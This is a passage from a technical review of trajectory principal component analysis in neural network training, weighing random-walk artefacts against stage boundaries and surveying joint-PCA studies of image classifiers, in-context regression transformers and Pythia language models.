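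Hoogland and colleagues use these shares as a test elsewhere in the paper. They applied PCA to the language model's vectors for positions in a text and got Lissajous curves. The first component explained 94.2% of the variance at step 6,400, far above the 61% expected of a random walk, so they concluded that the vectors lie roughly along a line. By the same test, the language model's path through training shows no excess over a random walk.

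The next comparison is between the forms and the turning times of a random walk. For the regression model, the researchers used 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints over 500,000 steps. They do not give the checkpoint spacing for the language model and show its scores only up to step 30,000, so the table covers two possible lengths.

| Random walk | Turn of score 2 | Turns of score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, equal steps | 250,000 | 167,000 and 333,000 |
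| Regression, steps proportional to the learning rate | 250,000 | 201,000 and 299,000 |
| Language, equal steps over 50,000 | 25,000 | 16,700 and 33,300 |
| Language, equal steps over 30,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 and 20,000 |

The second row accounts for changes in the regression model's learning rate, which scales the size of each update. That rate rose until halfway through training and then fell. The language model's learning rate was constant.

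The regression form at step 168,900, the one that matches no main LLC boundary, is within 1.3% of a turn in the equal-step walk, which is closer than any form comes to its LLC boundary. The language form at step 17,700 is within 6% of another turn in that walk, if the analysis covered all 50,000 steps. With so few events and several candidate times for each, a close match is easy to find, whether the candidates come from the LLC or from a random walk.

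Equal steps are also an unrealistic baseline. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein built a better one for a linear model trained on synthetic data. They measured how quickly the model's steps shrank and gave a random walk the same rate of decay. The two sets of projected paths looked very similar. The language model's decay rate is not public, but one can choose a rate that makes the second score turn at step 7,000 of 50,000. The third score then turns at about 3,900 and 10,900, and the three components explain 66%, 14% and 6% of the variance. The forms are at 7,000 and 17,700, so steadily shrinking steps do not reproduce their timing. A walk with a burst of movement around step 7,000 might reproduce it.

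The number of turns is more informative than their timing because it does not depend on step lengths. In a high-dimensional random walk, the first score never turns, the second turns once and the third turns twice.

The researchers' checks on *Q* reveal which scores turned near each form, because they left those scores out of the comparison.

| Form | Scores with a turn nearby |
|---|---|
| Language, 7,000 | 2 and 3 |
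| Language, 17,700 | 3 |
| Regression, 34,500 | 1 and 2 |
| Regression, 106,100 | 2 and 3 |
| Regression, 168,900 | 1 and 3 |

The regression model's first score turned twice and its second at least twice, so its path was not a free random walk, whatever its sequence of step lengths. This does not exclude every random process, because a pull towards a minimum can also make the first score turn. At its forms, the language model has exactly the turns that a random walk would have, with none in the first score, one in the second and two in the third. The language model's forms agree better with the LLC than the regression model's do, but its curves are harder to tell from random motion.

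In reply to the random-walk objection, Hoogland and colleagues argue that when only part of a score curve looks sinusoidal, that part can dominate the plots and the explained variance without making the other parts meaningless. The argument is reasonable for the regression model, whose curve has extra turns that support it. It is weaker for the language model, whose irregular waves could also come from a random walk that slows down. Randomising the signs of the steps between checkpoints, as described earlier, would show how much of the language model's curve is explained by its step lengths.

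### What each measure can detect

Only eight of the regression model's 80 outputs for each of its 1,024 sequences are predictions, so the extra turns in its path may not reflect changes in the predictions. The published scores show that the predictions alone cannot account for the path.

The plot of the first two scores has a cusp at step 34,500, so the first score was then close to the cusp's coordinate, 343. By step 106,100 it had fallen to 64. The square of that change is about 78,000. If the change had come entirely from the 8,192 predictions, they would have changed by a mean square of 9.5. But the model's mean squared error was only about 2 during this period, because predicting zero gives 4.125 and LR2 lowered the loss by 2.21. Two sets of predictions with a mean squared error of 2 can differ by a mean square of at most 8, and only if every error changes sign. Some of the movement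 must therefore have come from the 72 outputs that the training loss did not include. Most of it probably did, since the errors are unlikely to have reversed in this way.

Those outputs do not enter the loss, so changes in them cannot directly affect the LLC. Any real agreement between the two measures in the regression model would have to come from internal changes that affect both. One plausible candidate is the collapse of the final normalisation weights, which began towards the end of LR2. These weights feed all 80 outputs, and their collapse may also have lowered the LLC. Repeating the PCA on the eight predictions alone would show which forms remain.

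In the language model, an offset shared by all the logits similarly moves the trajectory without changing the loss, so the LLC does not detect it, though the effect is smaller. Other changes can affect the LLC while hardly moving the trajectory. For example, when a normalisation weight reaches zero, the parameters that act on the signal it scales can vary without changing the loss.

Even when both measures respond to the same change, they can place the boundary differently. The LLC rule marks where the LLC pauses in its rise or fall, while a form requires the path to change direction. A network that stops learning for a while and then continues in the same direction has an LLC plateau but no bend, and one that switches from one skill to another without slowing down can have a sharp bend while its LLC rises steadily. In a gradual transition, the path may begin to turn thousands of steps before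 the LLC levels off. This would fit the early forms at 34,500 and 106,100, but not the late ones in the language model.

With fixed sampler settings, the LLC estimate at a checkpoint uses only that checkpoint, although the smoothing also uses its neighbours. But the principal components use the entire run, so training for longer can shift a form that has already been found. A plateau in the LLC gives only a time, while a form also gives a point in function space that researchers can inspect. They found the repeated patterns at step 17,700 by inspecting such a point.

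## Comparing many training runs in shared components, 2024 to 2026

If a turn in a trajectory marks a real event, it should reappear when researchers repeat the run, and it should move or disappear when they change its cause. Applying PCA to each run separately makes both predictions hard to check. A score measures how far the network is from its run's average state along a direction fitted to that run, and both the average and the direction differ between runs. A score of 50 on component 2 could reflect repeated names in one run and word endings in another. Even when two runs share a leading subspace, their components can be rotated within it, as they often were in the protein simulations.

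Joint trajectory PCA fits one set of components to all the runs:

1. Run every checkpoint of every network on the same inputs, and list the outputs in the same order.
2. Stack the lists from all the runs into one matrix and subtract the overall mean.
3. Apply PCA to the whole matrix, and plot each run's scores as a separate curve.

Olsson and colleagues had already done this with the losses of models of different depths and sizes. The networks can have different architectures as long as their outputs mean the same thing.

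Pooling also changes what random motion looks like. Suppose *R* networks start at the same point and take independent high-dimensional random walks with equal steps. The walks are then at right angles to each other, so the first *R* − 1 components only describe how the runs move apart. Each of these components explains about 0.81/(*R* − 2/3) of the variance, and a run's score along it follows a quarter of a sine wave, without reversing direction. The half cosine that a single random walk shows in its first component appears only after these. But networks that learn the same task do not move independently. If all the runs followed the same random walk, the joint plot would show the same parabola as a single run.

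### Thousands of image classifiers

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks included fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention-based designs, trained with different optimisers, batch sizes, data augmentation and starting weights. Recording each run at about 70 points gave 151,407 models, and a smaller experiment on ImageNet added 792.

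They measured the difference between two models with the Bhattacharyya distance. If the models give class *c* the probabilities *p*<sub>c</sub> and *q*<sub>c</sub> for an image, the distance for that image is

−ln Σ<sub>c</sub> √(*p*<sub>c</sub>*q*<sub>c</sub>),

and the overall distance is the average over all images. Two points served as landmarks. "Ignorance" gives every class the same probability, and "truth" gives the correct class a probability of 1. With ten classes they are ½ ln 10, or 1.15, apart. A model's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss.

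Mao and colleagues turned distances into coordinates by putting them in a matrix *D*, subtracting the row and column averages, and multiplying by −½. If *D* contained squared Euclidean distances, the result would be the centred matrix *G* of dot products, and its eigenvectors would give ordinary PCA scores. Bhattacharyya distances may not fit in Euclidean space, so some eigenvalues can be negative. Separation along a component with a negative eigenvalue reduces the distance between two models. The second CIFAR-10 component had a negative eigenvalue, and some models that looked more than 4 units from truth on the plot were actually less than 0.2 from it. A bend in such a plot therefore needs checking against the actual distances.

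The first three components captured 76% of the structure of the CIFAR-10 training predictions, and the first 50 captured 98%. For ImageNet, three components captured nearly 84%. These figures are "explained stress", which uses squared eigenvalues and so favours large components. The first three components of a single random walk would score 92% on this measure and 83% on explained variance. Pooling the training runs makes the result much more impressive, since 2,296 independent random walks would score less than 0.1%. The networks clearly shared a path, but the figure is little help in determining whether that path had stages.

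Some of the similarity follows from the setup, because most networks start near ignorance and successful ones finish near truth, but this can't explain all of it. Networks that had first learned random labels started elsewhere, and their paths soon merged with the others. On test images, where different architectures end up with different errors, three components still captured 63%. The paths also did not follow the shortest route from ignorance to truth, along which a network would learn every image at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

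Networks also learn at different speeds, so identical paths can look different when compared at the same training step. Mao and colleagues instead measured each model's progress from 0 to 1, using the position of the closest point on the shortest route. At equal progress, architecture accounted for most of the differences between paths, followed by the optimisation method, and the starting weights had little effect. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but moved further along it with each update. Similarly, the same stage boundary could occur at different steps in two runs.

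*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) studies linear networks and argues that the low dimension comes from the task, not from a lack of flexibility in the networks. In the simplest case, a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the error along each principal direction of the inputs shrinks by a fixed factor per step, and faster in directions of larger variance. If the variances fall off steeply, the error changes noticeably along only a few directions during the run, so the outputs follow a smooth, low-dimensional path governed by the same rule throughout.

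### Two ways to solve a regression task

Mao and colleagues could label the beginning and end of training, and Carroll and colleagues could also label an intermediate solution that some networks passed. They trained 24 transformers, each with about 2.65 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on in-context linear regression. All began with the same parameters and differed mainly in task diversity, *M*, the number of linear rules in the training data. *M* ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further network received a new rule with every sequence. Each rule had eight coefficients, and each sequence had 16 noisy examples of one rule.

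A network can solve this task in two well-understood ways. Ridge regression estimates the coefficients from the examples seen so far, with a pull towards zero:

*t̂* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *X* holds the inputs, *Y* the outputs, and σ² = 0.125 is the noise variance. It works equally well on rules that were never in the training data, and it is the best possible method when the supply of rules is unlimited.

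The alternative is to memorise the *M* training rules and average them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far. A rule whose *E* is larger by 1 gets about 1/55 as much weight. This predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), has the lowest possible loss on the training rules but does worse on new ones. As *M* grows, its predictions approach those of ridge regression.

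The sets of rules were nested, so every network had trained on the same first rule. Carroll and colleagues recorded predictions on 512 sequences generated from that rule, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. With 2,203 checkpoints for each of 24 runs, the joint matrix had 52,872 rows. It contained only the networks' predictions, which avoided a problem in the 2024 regression analysis, where nine tenths of the coordinates were outputs that the loss did not include.

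The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. For 24 independent random walks, they would explain 7% if all steps were equal, and at most 9% if step lengths varied in the same sequence in every walk. The runs therefore shared a good deal of motion, although the plot left out nearly three quarters of the variance.

### Approaching ridge regression and leaving it

The first component followed the loss on the shared rule. The second tended to separate ridge regression from dMMSE, although Carroll and colleagues fitted the PCA without either predictor and projected both into the plot afterwards.

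| Training rules (*M*) | Path in the joint plot | Loss on new rules | Step of lowest loss on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Directly to dMMSE | Lowest almost at once | 0 to 40 |
| 6 and 8 | Starts to bend towards ridge | Dips partway | 1,360 and 1,860 |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE | Falls towards the ridge level, then rises | 2,570 to 14,700 |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two | Falls, then rises partway | 24,900 and 29,700 |
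| 362 and above | Directly to ridge | Falls and stays low | 28,300 to 150,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call the detour "transient ridge". The network first learns a general method, then loses some of that generality in exchange for better performance on the rules repeated in training. Earlier researchers had noticed the rise in loss on new rules. The joint plot shows that the networks' predictions on a familiar rule changed direction at the same time.

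The turns in the second score coincided with the lowest loss on new rules. Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in such plots can be Lissajous artefacts, and say they interpreted this one only because the loss on new rules showed the same trend. This agreement is good evidence because the loss has a known meaning and comes from separate sequences, with rules that played no part in the PCA.

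The other runs serve as a control, because all 24 had the same starting parameters, checkpoint times and learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose for the first 50,000 steps. A turn caused by the schedule or the smoothing should therefore appear at about the same step in every run. But the detour was missing at the lowest and highest values of *M*, and between them the turn generally came later as *M* increased. The study did not repeat the runs from other starting parameters, so it doesn't show how much the timing varies by chance. However, neighbouring values of *M* gave similar enough results that chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

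The shape of the curves was more sensitive to the choice of checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues' spacing formula puts nearly a fifth of the checkpoints in the first 2% of training. The logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave similar curves, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave fairly different curves. The number of sequences mattered much less, and 16 gave roughly the same result as 512.

The second component depended most on predictions made after two to four examples. That few examples can't determine eight coefficients, so the predictions depend heavily on whether the network has memorized the training rules. After many examples, ridge regression and dMMSE give almost the same answer, so a set of inputs with only long contexts would have hidden most of the difference between them.

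### What a labelled point adds

The 2024 paper derived the point *Q* of each form from the bend itself, so the existence of *Q* can't count against the interpretation, and what *Q* represents is still to be worked out. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues calculated ridge regression and dMMSE from formulas that do not involve the networks. Their explanation would have failed if a run had turned far from both.

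The labels can also be used to predict what should happen in other runs. Because dMMSE differs for each *M*, each network that memorises its rules should finish at its own point in the plot, and these points should move towards ridge regression as *M* grows. An unlabelled vertex at step 7,000 gives no basis for such a prediction about a run on different data.

However, a network could coincide with the ridge point in the plot and still make quite different predictions from ridge regression, because the plot omits 72.5% of the variance. The full squared distance between a network and a reference predictor is the squared distance in the plot plus the squared distance along all the omitted components. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured distances using all the predictions, to see which networks approximated ridge regression at the turn and which approximated dMMSE at the end. They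 caution that even a match on these sequences doesn't establish that a network follows the idealised method on every input.

Few tasks have solutions that anyone can write down, and natural language has no equivalent of the ridge formula. Simple statistics could still provide some reference points. Hoogland and colleagues had already calculated how often each token follows each other token in the training data. One could convert these frequencies to log-probabilities and plot them alongside the language model's own, to see whether the model's path bends near them at the end of the first stage.

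### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues tried to explain why a network reaches a solution it later abandons using the Bayesian free energy, the trade-off between loss and LLC that also motivated the plateau rule. This trade-off favours a simple solution early in training and a more accurate one later.

With very few rules, dMMSE should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so neither would favour ridge regression. With more rules, memorising them should still give a lower loss but require a higher LLC, which would favour ridge regression at first. With very many rules, dMMSE's advantage in loss becomes so small that training may end before it matters.

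The measurements mostly fit. The gap in loss between the two idealised predictors shrank as *M* grew. Among fully trained networks that had approached dMMSE, the estimated LLC rose with *M* and passed the value for ridge regression at about the *M* where the detours began. At large *M*, the estimates settled at the ridge value. This argument uses the LLC differently from the 2024 paper, since it compares the complexity of two identified solutions and doesn't depend on finding plateaus.

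The evidence is weakest at intermediate and large *M*. Under this explanation, complexity should increase with every added rule, but the estimates for dMMSE stopped rising above *M* = 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may not have fully approximated dMMSE. At large *M*, no network reached dMMSE, so its complexity could not be estimated.

The final networks also may not be the solutions that competed halfway through training, so the researchers estimated the LLC throughout each run. For some of the smaller intermediate values of *M*, it spiked around the turn, as expected if the network moved from a simple solution to a complex one. For larger values, the spike was weaker or absent. Those turns happened close to a drop in the LLC that occurred in every run, and this drop may have hidden the spike.

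Sampling adds some uncertainty to the estimates, since most of the chains appeared far from converged on the Geweke diagnostic, a standard test. Carroll and colleagues set this result aside because the early and late parts of the chains differed by less than 2% at 22 of the 25 checkpoints they examined. The estimates are probably good enough for the broad trend with *M*, but less so for small differences between neighbouring runs.

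The Bayesian account also implies that if dMMSE has any advantage in loss, it should eventually replace ridge regression for every finite *M*, yet networks trained on 362 or more rules never left ridge regression. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many rules, or training may have been too short. They may also have lost the ability to change after many of their internal weights collapsed, or gradient descent may follow a different principle. The threshold was slightly lower for smaller networks, which gives the capacity explanation some support, but Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

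### The 2025 revision

In August 2025, Hoogland and colleagues released the *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* version of the 2024 paper. This version uses only the LLC to identify stages. Neither the main text nor the appendices contain forms, cusps or trajectories of model outputs. The only remaining PCA is of the language model's vectors for positions in a text.

The revision gives no reason for the removal. It cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of probing loss landscapes with dimension reduction, but the remark is part of a review of earlier work and does not mention the forms. All four researchers who wrote the transient ridge study are also authors on the revision. They had used trajectory PCA only seven months earlier, so they had evidently not given up on the method altogether.

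The 2024 paper had tried to support substages with forms. Hoogland and colleagues later mention these substages only as a possibility, noting that performance on extreme inputs may reveal additional substages in LR2 and LR3.

### Language models of different sizes

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied joint PCA to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They represented a model's state by the log-probability it gave to each of 10,000 texts, excluding 300 texts with erratic values.

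Before the PCA, they centred the data in the usual way, by subtracting each text's average over the models, and also subtracted each model's average over the texts. The second subtraction removes the overall improvement in log-probability, so the trajectory shows only which texts gained more than others. After both subtractions, the squared distance between two models, divided by the number of texts, is approximately twice their Kullback-Leibler divergence.

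On the leading components, the score curves of the five model sizes overlapped. On lower components, such as the eleventh and twelfth, the curves separated and looked noisier. This suggests that the largest changes during training are common to all the sizes. Kishino and colleagues had to plot the parameters of each model separately, because each size has a different number of them, so the relative positions and orientations of those paths were arbitrary.

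They also saw a spiral in the late trajectory of the 2.8-billion-parameter model when they plotted it with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. They attributed the spiral mainly to the plotting method because the spiral's period grew when they increased perplexity, the setting that controls how many neighbours count. Changing the kernel width or the checkpoint spacing is a similar test of whether a bend in trajectory PCA is an artefact.

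Kishino and colleagues also measured how the squared distance from a starting point grew with elapsed time *t*. In a free random walk it grows in proportion to *t*, and more generally it may grow as *t*<sup>c</sup>. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, *c* was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the parameters but only 0.15 to 0.33 for the log-probabilities, so the parameters kept diffusing almost freely while the models' behaviour barely spread. They think this is partly because many different parameter settings produce the same outputs.

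A free random walk is therefore a reasonable baseline for parameters late in training but a poor one for outputs. If the outputs follow fractional Brownian motion, a random process whose spread can grow at any such rate, with *c* = 0.2, the first component of a single run would explain about 15% of the variance, compared with 61% for a free walk. Late noise in the outputs would then probably not dominate the leading components. The result covers large models that had already settled down, so it doesn't rule out walk-like motion during the fast early changes, where most of the proposed stage boundaries are.

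### From outputs to internal responses

Two other papers from 2025 replaced the outputs with susceptibilities, which measure how a part of a network responds to a small change in the data distribution. *Structural Inference* (2025) adapts the joint method of Carroll and colleagues to a small language model. For each dataset, it records the susceptibilities of all the attention heads at each checkpoint, which gives a curve through a space with one dimension per head. It uses the shared components to compare the effects of different kinds of text on one network, whereas the earlier studies compared different networks on the same inputs. It also standardises the susceptibilities before computing the components, so that the heads with the largest responses do not dominate.

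*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applies PCA to the susceptibilities of individual tokens. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens in induction patterns spread out along the second component, and that component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The paper uses these figures to check that a similar thickening in a UMAP plot was not just a visual artefact, since UMAP can distort distances. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, induction heads formed over almost the same interval, from step 8,500 to 17,000, although step numbers from separate training runs are only roughly comparable. Because the token labels came from the text itself, the component's growth could be linked to induction without interpreting the shape of a curve.
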